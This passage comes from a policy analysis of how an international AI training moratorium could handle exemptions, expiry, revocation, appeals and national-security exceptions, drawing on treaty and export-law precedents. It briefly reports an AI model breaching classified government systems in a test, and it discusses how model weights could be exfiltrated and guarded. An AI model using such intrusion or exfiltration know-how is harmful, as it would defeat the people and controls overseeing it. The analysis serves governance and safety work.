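Advocates of openness could object that the public gets the harmless fields while governments keep the interesting ones. The scheme does limit outsiders, who can find a data total that doesn't fit the FLOP count but can't tell from the register whether the finished model is dangerous. The publication delays could also be abused if the technical body is slow to accept a final report. A fixed publication date, such as day 180, would prevent that. If a state persuades the technical body to restrict a field further, the entry should record that it did so and on what ground.

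A drug company could object that its entry would warn competitors about its plans. Japan's defence entry weakens the claim that such facts are too sensitive to publish, although disclosing the use of a heat insulator reveals less than disclosing a research programme. The company could describe its purpose broadly, as "reads medical images", and name the disease only in the final report. A frontier developer would also dislike publishing the size of its model. But an applicant is asking other countries to accept a risk, and a model's size reveals much less than its code.

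Security officials might object to sharing anything with all parties. If each of 190 governments had an independent 1% chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 85%, compared with 2% for two governments. Drafters should therefore assume that information in the "states" fields will probably leak eventually. A leaked start date does little harm once training is over. Training methods stay with the reviewers because a leak of those could never be undone.

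The case for withholding is most doubtful for the address. If the chips are in a hospital basement, withholding the address gives little protection, because the list of members already narrows the search to a handful of buildings. It would help more if the consortium rented space in a commercial data centre. In either case, the hospitals would be safer assuming that thieves know the address.

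## Expiry, renewal and revocation

A register entry also needs an end date, which is hard to choose for a training run. The hospitals' run takes 48 days, including its two pauses for tests, but the finished model lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. An exemption that expires when training stops does nothing to control the model afterward.

### Four kinds of limit

An exemption can end on a set date, after a set amount of computing or number of runs, or after an event such as a failed test, a breach of the conditions or a discovery that changes the risk.

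Under eCFR's *Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*, an American arms export licence ends after four years or when the exporter has shipped everything it covers, whichever comes first. Anything unshipped by the expiry date needs a new application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also gives most of its licences four years, and it limits goods by quantity and value. It sets no such limit for software and technology, which is understandable because buyers can copy them. Its emergency licences expire by the end of the month after issue.

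| Limit | Advantage | Weakness for training |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Clears out unused permissions | Leaves the amount of training open |
| Computing used | Inspectors can measure it | Stops mattering once the model is finished |
| Number of runs | Easy to count | Developers can dispute whether a restart is a new run |
| Event | Responds to new evidence | Somebody has to notice the event and agree that it happened |

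For training, the best combination is a FLOP limit and a short window for starting. The hospitals might get 3 × 10^24 FLOP to use within six months of approval. Limiting the number of runs as well would add little, since restarting a crashed run uses up the same FLOP allowance.

Keeping and using the model requires a separate permission. An expiry date and a triggering event are better limits for this permission, because a model can become more dangerous even in storage if somebody discovers a cheap way to adapt it. The hospitals could have permission to hold their model for three years at a time, and lose that permission earlier if such a method appeared.

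### Mercury exemptions that end

The Minamata Convention on Mercury, which governments adopted in 2013, bans the manufacture and trade of many products that contain mercury, such as certain batteries, lamps and thermometers, and some industrial processes that use it. Article 6, in the United Nations text of the treaty, lets states claim exemptions and fixes when they end:

1. A state registers by writing to the secretariat when it joins the treaty, with a statement of why it needs the exemption. Nobody has to approve it.
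2. The exemption ends five years after the date of the ban, or sooner if the state chooses.
3. The conference of the parties may extend it by up to five years, once per product. The state has to justify the request and describe what it is doing to make the exemption unnecessary.
4. No state may hold an exemption more than ten years after the date of the ban.

An exemption's term runs from the start of the ban, not from registration, so a state that joins late gets less time. A state also can't use an exemption to open a new plant that relies on a banned process.

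The Minamata Convention's register of exemptions lists 14 states, 13 of them for products and six for processes. Registration is so easy that four states claimed exemptions for the whole list of banned products. Ten of the 13 product exemptions lapsed at the end of 2025. Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for more time, the first states to do so, and the parties granted all three requests in *Decision MC-6/7* (2025).

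The extensions were narrower than the original exemptions. India had registered for every product but kept only four categories. Bangladesh may now only import, and its permission ends in 2027 for one kind of lamp, in 2028 for switches and in 2030 for batteries and pesticides.

Campaigners were still unhappy. IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, told delegates that countries had already had more than enough time. It also complained that six countries had registered process exemptions until 2030, though the register shows five, all for making chlorine. According to Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* (2025), several delegates doubted that the requests met the treaty's criteria, and African countries asked for clear procedures in future. Under the timetable in Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025), a state should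 preferably apply six months before the conference, but two months is enough.

Three requests are too few to show how strict the conference will be. So far, though, most of the exemptions have ended by automatic expiry and none by a vote. The final cut-off for the 2020 bans comes in 2030, so nobody yet knows whether it will hold.

Drafters of a moratorium should avoid a weak point in the treaty, which lets a single renewal keep an exemption open to latecomers. A product's exemption closes to new states after five years unless another state holds an extension. In 2025 the parties declared that states could no longer register exemptions for the 2020 dates, but they did not mention this exception.

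### Why a fixed limit loosens

The capability gained from each FLOP increases every year, whereas the toxicity of a kilogram of mercury stays the same. Estimates of the rate of increase vary widely.

The usual estimate, that training efficiency improves threefold each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives their range as roughly two to six. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that their data stop in 2023 and cover pretraining. For models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, it estimates that the compute needed to match a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but calls this method "quite unreliable".

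| Yearly improvement | What 3 × 10^24 FLOP in two years would match today |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 3 × 10^26 |
| 60 times | 1.1 × 10^28 |

The rate in the bottom row is probably too high, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks that such estimates rely on. These rates may not apply to a model that reads scans, since nearly all the evidence concerns general language models. A moratorium that restricted AI research would also slow improvement, but AI systems that did the research themselves could speed it up.

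Improvement also depends on scale and comes in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a total gain of only about eight times for models trained with 10^15 FLOP, a billionth of the cap, while an earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000 times over ten years. The switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, which most language models now use, accounts for 72% of the gains measured in the paper, on a logarithmic scale. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this switch alone cut the computing needed by 7.2 times, or about two years' progress at once. A schedule that lowers a limit smoothly could therefore be badly wrong from one month to the next.

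Chip prices also fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with the threefold annual gain in efficiency, that makes a given capability about 15 times cheaper after two years, so matching the hospitals' $1.7 million run would cost roughly $110,000. After one year, matching it would take 10^24 FLOP, which fits under the general cap. If nobody lowers the cap, anyone could then train an equivalent model with ordinary approval, and the hospitals' exemption would no longer allow anything the general rules don't.

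The problem is worst for long licences. If the hospitals had four years to start their run, as an American exporter does, and waited until the last day, it would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, even at the threefold rate. This is the main argument for the six-month window.

General authorisations need a compute limit that falls automatically. The one for medical imaging allows 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If it fell threefold each year, it would drop to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and to about 5.6 × 10^23 after two, which is below the general cap. Hospitals could keep training models as good as today's, but they would need an individual licence for anything better. That seems right for a rule meant to stop capability from increasing, though doctors will dislike it.

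Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an emergency cut to the thresholds lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either the United States or China can block approval, so either government could restore the looser limit on its own. An emergency cut would be safer if it stood until both governments agreed to reverse it.

### Who can order a halt

In MIRI's later draft, the technical body can pause one training run or a whole class of runs if monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", until it thinks they can safely continue. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website gives an agency the same power. The training article doesn't define "worrisome", and it includes no time limit, no hearing and no procedure for withdrawing a carve-out altogether.

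American export law goes much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already at sea. When BIS revised this rule in 2011, it explained in its *Export Administration Regulations* that it could revoke a licence without a violation, because the United States might later acquire a foreign policy or other interest in stopping the deal. *Protective administrative measures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, also allows temporary orders that cut off a company's exports to prevent an imminent violation.

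A false statement in the application has a harsher effect, because it voids the licence from the day of issue. Under MIRI's draft, the developer would then have been training without authorisation all along, and the other parties would have to presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. That is a reasonable penalty for lying but too severe for an honest mistake, such as a hospital clerk getting the number of scans wrong. A moratorium should reserve it for deliberate falsehoods about things that affect the decision.

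How quickly training must stop depends on the cluster. The hospitals complete about 3% of their run per day, so if an order takes two days to arrive, they complete only about 6% more of the run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach the cap in under three hours, so either someone on site must be able to stop training or the software must stop it automatically.

Halting is cheap compared with the harm it might prevent. The engineers can resume from the last checkpoint, and 72 idle hours would cost the hospitals about $147,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It makes sense to halt first and hear the hospitals afterwards, provided that the halt is short:

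- An inspector from the technical body can stop training for up to 72 hours.
- The hospitals get the reason in writing within 24 hours and can reply before the 72 hours are up.
- The director then lets the run resume or extends the halt for up to 30 days.
- The review board decides within those 30 days whether to revoke the exemption, and the hospitals can appeal.

American and Chinese inspectors should be able to request a halt but not order one, because that power would give each government another veto that it could use every week. Any halt order should also be specific. When the US government restricted Fable 5, it gave Anthropic no details, so Anthropic could not tell what it had to fix.

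The board may have to revoke an exemption even though the holder has kept every promise. If researchers found an easy way to turn scan-reading models into something dangerous, for example, the hospitals would have to stop using them. The hospitals would then have a fair claim to be repaid what they had spent on chips. Repaying them would also make it easier for the board to revoke, because its members would not be ruining a blameless applicant.

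### What happens to the weights

Nobody can recall weights the way BIS can recall a shipment, so the board must have them deleted, put them in custody, or let the hospitals keep them under tighter conditions.

The right option depends on why the exemption was revoked. If the hospitals sent two reports late, deleting the model would punish the patients. If they used undeclared data, inspectors could seal the weights until someone had tested what the model learned from it. If a test showed a dangerous ability, they should delete nearly everything, though researchers might want one sealed copy to find out what went wrong. If a thief already has the weights, deleting the hospitals' copy achieves nothing, and other governments need to know quickly what the model can do.

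Under MIRI's draft, the sponsoring state has to give the technical body any checkpoint it asks for, including the final model, so a deletion order would also have to cover the technical body's copies. Keeping every exempt model in one central store would also make that store an attractive target for theft.

The draft counts broken or surplus chips as working until the technical body has certified that they were destroyed under supervision. This looks like a useful model for weights. Inspectors could count every saved copy on the hospitals' list as live until they had watched someone destroy the disk. But weights are much easier to copy than chips, and an unlisted copy could be anywhere.

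A later inspection cannot rule out that someone stole a copy of the model, so the hospitals have to collect the evidence from the first day of training. A model of 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in less than half an hour. If the cluster's only outside link carried one megabit per second, the transfer would take over 18 days and would appear in the logs. Inspectors would also have to control which disks entered and left the building.

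Encryption would help with copies nobody knows about. If the cluster saved only encrypted checkpoints and the hospitals and the technical body each held half the key, destroying one half would make every encrypted copy useless. Encryption would not help against someone who had copied the weights from the chips' memory during training, when the weights have to be readable. Even with all these measures, inspectors could at most say that a copy was unlikely.

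Revocation is therefore worth much less once the run has passed the cap, and the board should do most of its hesitating before then.

### Expire by default or renew by default

Under presumed renewal, a permission continues unless an official objects. A hospital that had built a cancer clinic around a model would want this, and so would an overworked regulator. But as with tacit approval, a permission can survive simply because nobody looked at it. Under automatic expiry, the holder has to justify the permission again, and if the regulator is slow, the clinic loses its model through no fault of its own.

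Permission to train should always expire automatically, because the hospitals lose nothing they have already made. Unused FLOP should lapse rather than carry over to another run. As a compromise, permission to keep the finished model could continue for up to 90 days past its expiry date if the hospitals applied for renewal on time. It would then end, even if their application was still under review.

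There should also be a limit on renewals, after which the holder has to apply again. Reviewers have to look at the whole file for a fresh application, but for a renewal they tend to ask only what has changed. An old American licence for frequent exporters, described in the 2003 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Action on SCL applications*, had such a limit. It lasted four years and could be extended once for another four, and then the company had to apply again with full documents.

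Licence conditions on model weights should continue to apply after the licence ends. The American rule would be dangerous to copy, because when goods that needed a licence later qualify for an exception, BIS frees the exporter from most of the old licence conditions. Under a similar rule, if the parties widened the general authorisation for imaging to cover written reports, the hospitals would no longer have to guard their weights as the licence required.

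### Ending the moratorium itself

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines when to loosen a whole agreement. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute like MIRI's. None of the arms and environmental treaties he surveyed lists the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied state can leave.

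Conditions for ending a moratorium can be judged by whether they track the real risk, respect sovereignty, are easy to verify and have precedents. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has precedents, but it tracks the risk badly. Developers who expect the moratorium to lapse can prepare a burst of training for the day after, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. A condition based on progress in safety tracks the risk best, but nobody has agreed what progress would be enough. An absence of AI accidents is easy to check, but someone who wanted the moratorium to continue could cause an accident.

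Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in response to extraordinary events. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the parties could respond if a country outside the agreement started one.

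What happens by default when the five years end matters more than the length of the term. An extension needs agreement, so a state that wants to resume training can refuse to extend. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until the dangers have gone, possibly for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Finke would reply that states are more likely to sign an agreement if they can leave it, and less likely to break it. He is probably right about signing, but his plan ends the cap automatically, before anyone knows whether it is safe to lift.

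### How renewals can end a pause

The parties could also effectively end a moratorium without voting on it, by letting exemptions accumulate. Suppose that each year the board permits 50 new developers to do one training run above the cap, and renews 90% of existing permissions. After ten years, the number of holders is 50 × (1 − 0.9^10) ÷ 0.1, or about 326. If each holder trains one model a year, they would train at least six times as many large models as the 25 to 50 a year that developers were probably training before mid-2025. If each permission could be renewed only once, as in the mercury treaty, the number of holders would level off at 95.

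Those decisions could all be sensible, and if the 326 models were all narrow and well guarded, the moratorium would still be working. But a reviewer compares each renewal with last year's permission, even though the same number of FLOP now produces a more capable model. Methyl bromide exemptions shrank under annual renewal because substitutes kept improving, whereas better algorithms make each AI exemption more attractive to its holder.

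The simplest protection is to limit the FLOP that all exempt runs combined may use in a year. The parties could lower this limit as efficiency improves and require a vote on the moratorium itself before anyone exceeds it, so that states wanting to end the pause would have to say so.

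## Appeals by applicants and challenges by other states

The hospitals can be wronged by a refusal, an unreasonable condition or a long delay. Other states are wronged if the board approves a training run it should have refused. These complaints need different procedures, because an objecting state may win its case after the model has been trained.

### Appealing an American export decision

An American exporter can appeal a decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. Under the bureau's *Part 756*, the exporter has 45 days from the date on the written notice to appeal, and must explain precisely why the decision should change. The Under Secretary can hold an informal hearing or refuse one, and must give a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time". That decision is final. The bureau's original decision stays in force during the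 appeal, so a company that has lost its licence can't ship while it waits unless the Under Secretary grants a stay.

The Under Secretary heads the office that made the decision and can pass the appeal to another official there. Companies can't use this appeal to get off the Entity List. An applicant who has waited a year for an answer probably can't use it either, because there is no written notice to appeal.

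Courts provide little further review. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the general law for suing federal agencies, so a company can usually argue only that the bureau violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. If a case reaches a judge, the government can submit classified evidence that the company never sees. The bureau doesn't seem to publish how many appeals succeed. The number is probably small, because officials review their own office's work with no deadline and little risk of a lawsuit.

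### Checking a decision or making it again

A moratorium's appeal panel could review either the legality or the merits of the board's decision. In a legality review, the panel would check whether the board followed its rules, considered the evidence and gave reasons, and would send the application back if the board hadn't. In a merits review, the panel would decide the application from scratch.

Merits review is risky if only applicants can ask for it. Suppose the board wrongly approves 5% of dangerous applications and wrongly refuses 10% of harmless ones, and every refused applicant appeals to a panel with the same error rates. If the two bodies' mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmless applications are refused in the end. But the share of dangerous applications approved rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%. In practice the two bodies would often make the same mistakes, so both effects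 would be smaller.

Reviewing only the legality of a decision avoids most of this problem. The panel could find that a member with a conflict of interest had voted, or that the board had misread the category for narrow medical text, without forming its own view of the model. The hospitals would lose less than it seems, because they could improve a refused application and file it again, as the Berkeley scientists did with their frost bacteria.

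Conditions are better suited to merits review. If the board required a week-long test after every 10^23 FLOP, the hospitals would need 30 tests, and their chips would stand idle for 210 days. That would cost about $10 million, six times as much as the training. A panel could replace this condition with a cheaper one that gave the same protection.

### Appeals against delay

Article IV of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version of MIRI's draft, lets a state appeal to the director or the council against "excessive" delay in reviewing a run below the cap. It doesn't define "excessive" or specify what the director can do about the delay. The council is the better choice because the director manages the staff who are late, and the council's ordinary decisions need only a majority. But only a state can appeal, so the hospitals would have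 to persuade their government to do so, and the right doesn't appear to cover a delayed carve-out.

Scher and colleagues left out this appeal. If the American inspector didn't sign, the hospitals' state could at most raise a dispute with the United States, and the dispute would go to a council where the United States has a veto.

### Japan's research whaling

The fullest example of a state challenging another's exemptions is the International Court of Justice case *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Under a 1946 convention, a government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", but must report each permit to the International Whaling Commission. The commission's scientists comment on proposed permits beforehand but can't block them. The convention's catch limits don't apply to whaling under a valid permit.

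The commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and started a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. Its ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced the programme with a larger one, JARPA II, which had no end date. Australia sued Japan in May 2010, and New Zealand later intervened.

Japan argued that the state issuing a permit was in the best position to judge it. At first it also argued that the court could intervene only against decisions that were arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith, but by the end of the hearings it accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable. Australia argued that the convention set an objective requirement. The judges agreed that a state has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but held that whether the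 whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and conduct were reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Japan had to explain the basis for its decision. The judges declined to define scientific research, examine officials' private motives or require the best possible design. They accepted that a state could sell the meat to fund research, but not that it could kill extra whales to raise money.

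Japan's own figures did much of the damage:

| Species | Target per year | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan kept these targets for years while maintaining that it could get meaningful results from far smaller catches. According to the International Court of Justice, this suggested that the targets were larger than the research needed. The targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to give useful results by Japan's own calculations. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and didn't address the programme's aims.

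The judges also found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods. Australian scientists and others had spent years getting similar information from satellite tags, small tissue samples, photographs and sound recordings, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The laws of whaling*, which gives the winning side's account.

The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the research exemption, so Japan had broken the moratorium every year since 2005. It ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more for JARPA II. It also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had properly submitted its plan for scientific comment, which shows that a state can follow the review procedure and still misuse the exemption.

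UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reports that Japan said it would comply. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it withdrew its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine living resources. That winter it began a new Antarctic research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, but ended the Antarctic hunt.

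The hospitals would probably pass the court's test, because their pilot runs would show why they needed a model of this size. But the test measures only whether a programme fits its purpose, so a well-designed run to train a model that designs viruses could pass too. An AI panel would therefore also have to examine the board's reasoning about danger.

A moratorium also couldn't rely on the same court by default. The whaling case went ahead because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, but the United States and China have not accepted its jurisdiction over disputes in general. The parties would have to write a court or tribunal into the agreement.

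### Challenge inspections

Some disputes depend on what is happening inside a building. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, solely to establish facts about a possible violation. The inspected state must give access but may protect unrelated secrets. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows only specially designated inspectors to do this work.

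An accused state can't easily stop an inspection. The convention's council has 12 hours to block the request, and doing so requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have 84 hours to work. With the minimum notice, the process takes up to eight and a half days.

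No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection* argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes on Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma.

An inspection could have reduced any danger from the suspected sites without the use of force, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019).

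Governments probably have reasons not to request an inspection. A request is a serious accusation, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused state looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. The request may also reveal what the accuser's spies know, and the accused state can demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

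MIRI's draft uses the same idea but changes the vote. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas an AI inspection would need approval first. In the book version, a majority of the council would have to approve. In the later version, both the United States and China would have to, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres. They could still use their intelligence agencies to watch each other, but a third country that suspected a violation at an American laboratory would have little recourse.

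An inspection would also do little to settle a dispute about the hospitals. Inspectors already visit their cluster, and a state that thinks the board was wrong to allow training on text is not claiming that anything has been hidden.

### Disputes under MIRI's draft

Under the dispute article that Scher and colleagues propose, a state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, the director and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

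The article sets no deadline for the council's ruling and doesn't suspend the disputed training run. It also applies to violations, and a run with a valid exemption doesn't violate the moratorium, so a state that thought the exemption itself was a mistake might have no grounds for a challenge.

Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for a ruling before resorting to cyber or military action. But a state that fears a training run has less reason to wait if the run continues during the dispute. Suspending it would remove much of the pressure to act first.

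### Whether a challenge stops the run

The hospitals need 34 days of training, and they pass the cap on day 12. The table shows how much of the run they could finish during each procedure if nothing stopped them.

| Procedure | Time | Training finished meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation under MIRI's dispute article | 5 days | 15% |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Up to 8.5 days | 25% |
| American export appeal | Up to 45 days to file, then no fixed limit | Possibly all |
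| Lawsuit over the Berkeley bacteria, up to the first order | About 8 months | All |
| Whaling case | 1,400 days | All, 41 times over |

Only the first two procedures would end before the run passed the cap, and neither produces a ruling. Japan's ships also kept hunting during the whaling case, killing 273 minke whales in two of the four seasons before the judgment. Australia could have asked the court for an interim order but didn't. The judgment could still protect the next season's whales, whereas a ruling against the hospitals on day 35 would come after the model was fully trained.

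A challenge therefore has to stop the run automatically at the cap, but allow training up to that point. Other states would learn of the run from the declaration, 30 days before it starts. The hospitals could begin training on schedule and finish their first test on day 18 of the run. If a state objected as soon as it saw the declaration, the panel would have about 48 days to rule before the hospitals were due to pass the cap, so an honest applicant might lose no time.

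EU law on public contracts has a similar rule. Authorities must usually wait at least ten days between choosing a supplier and signing the contract, and a legal challenge in that period blocks the signing at least until a review body decides whether to extend the block. The reason is much the same, since a signed contract is hard to undo.

A state should also be able to get a two-week stay if new evidence appears after the run passes the cap. The stay would cost the hospitals about $690,000 in idle chips. If the challenge concerned $1 billion in damage, the limit in Anthropic's draft bill, the stay would be worth that cost if it had more than about a 1 in 1,450 chance of preventing the damage. This estimate leaves out the harm to patients who have to wait for the model.

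### Rivals who object in bad faith

A state could use an automatic stay to hold up a rival state's drug company or to gain leverage in a tariff dispute. If 190 states objected one after another and each triggered a two-week stay, they could delay a hospital exemption by more than seven years.

The simplest remedy is to hear all objections together. States would have to object during the 30-day notice period unless they had new evidence, and the run would face only one stay, however many objected. The stay should have an end date, which the panel could extend once if it gave reasons. The stay would then lapse, because the board has already approved the run. This carries some risk if the panel is slow, but otherwise a rival could block a run indefinitely by making the case complicated.

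An objection should also have to identify an error in the board's reasons or offer evidence that the board didn't have. One panel member from an uninvolved state could check this within two days.

Fines would deter some governments more than others. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its council to consider making a state that abuses challenge inspections pay some of the cost. The hospitals' idle chips cost about $49,000 a day, which a large government would readily pay to delay a rival. Losing the automatic stay for a year would be a better penalty. The state could still object, but it would have to persuade the panel to stop the run.

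MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a country's allies could try to use up the allowance with harmless requests. A limit on objections to exemptions should instead apply to each state that objects.

If the United States and China kept the vetoes that Scher and colleagues propose for them, neither should also get an automatic stay. The other parties need a stay more because they have no veto.

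## National-security exceptions

Reviews, inspections and appeals work only if applicants show their files to outsiders. Armed forces and intelligence agencies usually will not, so their governments would probably ask for a national-security exception that lets them train above the cap for defence purposes without the ordinary review. Other states would worry most about a self-judging clause, which lets the state invoking the exception decide whether it meets the conditions.

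### Why states would want one

The most urgent reason for a national-security exception is defence against cyberattack. In the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos got into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. Rudd was presumably describing a test. Miotti uses the claim to argue for a ban, but many generals would conclude that they need a model at least as good to find the security holes before an enemy does, and that enemy might be a criminal group that has signed no agreement.

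Governments would also fear that a rival might sign the agreement and cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so neither side has much margin if the other keeps training in secret. Chips are also hard to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, in which researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them but located the buildings for only 15%. The count focused on large sites, and intelligence agencies presumably know more. An honest state that found evidence of cheating would want to resume training at once, without waiting for a council on which the cheating state might have a veto.

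Some buildings also hold secrets that no foreign inspector may see. An intelligence agency may own far more than 16 H100s for work unrelated to AI, and an inspector who watched those chips might learn which codes the agency was breaking.

States may exempt themselves on national-security grounds whether or not the agreement allows it. Finke similarly thinks that states are more likely to break an agreement they cannot leave. If states had to declare an exception, the other parties would at least know that something was happening.

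### Why it could undo the moratorium

An ordinary exemption becomes harder to justify as the planned model becomes more capable, but a security exception becomes easier to justify, because the most capable general model is probably also the best at attacking and defending computer networks. A company that could not get an ordinary exemption for such a model could offer to build it for a defence ministry.

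Other states most fear the models that a national-security exception would allow. MIRI argues that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every state's security, and that governments that realise this may attack first. An exception meant to protect a country could therefore give its rivals a reason to bomb its data centres. The danger would continue after the emergency ended, because the country could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted the model.

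Even honest states would use the exception often. Suppose ten states could afford a run above the cap, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of sincerely believing it faces an emergency. The chance that at least one invokes the exception within a year is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Its rivals would then see that as an emergency and have reason to invoke the exception themselves.

Whether a national-security exception makes a state safer depends on which danger is greater. If the greater danger is an enemy with better AI, a state may be safer with an exception. If it is that developers will lose control of a model, the exception endangers the state that uses it, since a military has no better way of controlling such a model than a company does. Miotti takes the second view and argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence. A government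 could agree and still want a model that was excellent at cyberdefence but far short of superintelligence, though it could not be sure in advance that training would produce only that.

### The security exception in trade law

The best-known self-judging clause is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. It lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or occurs during a war or another emergency in international relations.

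Governments long disagreed about whether anyone else could review such a claim. In April 2019 a WTO panel ruled on the question for the first time, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods on their way through Russia to Central Asia. Russia argued that only the state concerned could judge its own security, and the United States supported that view. The panel disagreed and examined three points:

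- whether a war or emergency existed, which the panel could decide as a question of fact;
- whether Russia had described its security interests clearly enough to show good faith, although it could choose those interests itself;
- whether the restrictions were a plausible way of protecting them.

Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. In December 2022 other panels ruled against the United States, which had defended its steel and aluminium tariffs on security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to a body that no longer had any members, which left them without legal force.

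A moratorium could follow the panel's approach to emergencies by listing the events that count, such as an armed attack or a confirmed violation by another party, and letting its own panel decide whether one had occurred. Almost every applicant would pass the plausibility test, because a capable general model could plausibly help with any defence task. The court in the whaling case applied a stricter test, asking whether a programme's design and size fitted its stated aims.

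### Nuclear material for submarines

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty forbids them nuclear explosives but not nuclear fuel for warships, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for non-explosive military use. The state must promise not to use the material in a weapon, keep the agency informed of its quantity and composition, and agree with the agency on when inspections will stop and resume. The agency has no say over the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

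No state had used this clause when Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. Australia asked the IAEA in March 2023 to start negotiating an arrangement. The American submarines it plans to buy run on weapons-grade uranium, and critics fear that a less trustworthy state will cite the precedent. Australia has said that it will receive the reactors as sealed units and will not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. China opposes the deal and wants all the agency's members to have a say in the terms.

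A moratorium could let a state take a declared number of chips out of monitoring and return them later, as nuclear safeguards agreements allow with uranium. Inspectors can measure the returned uranium to check whether any is missing, but a returned chip would show no sign of having trained a forbidden model.

The distinction between explosive and other military uses is easier to adapt to AI. An AI version would let armed forces run existing models in a closed building but not train new ones there. Scher and colleagues explain that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Slow cables would therefore largely prevent training. Inspectors could install and seal the cables before the ministry closed the building to outsiders, though they would have to return to check the seals.

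### Exclusions in AI law and American chemical law

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If the developer also sells the system for civilian purposes, the Act covers the civilian version but not the army's use. Nobody has to invoke this exclusion or give reasons for it. That is tolerable in a law about products within the EU, whose member states remain responsible for their own security, but the same exclusion in a moratorium would exempt the largest state programmes.

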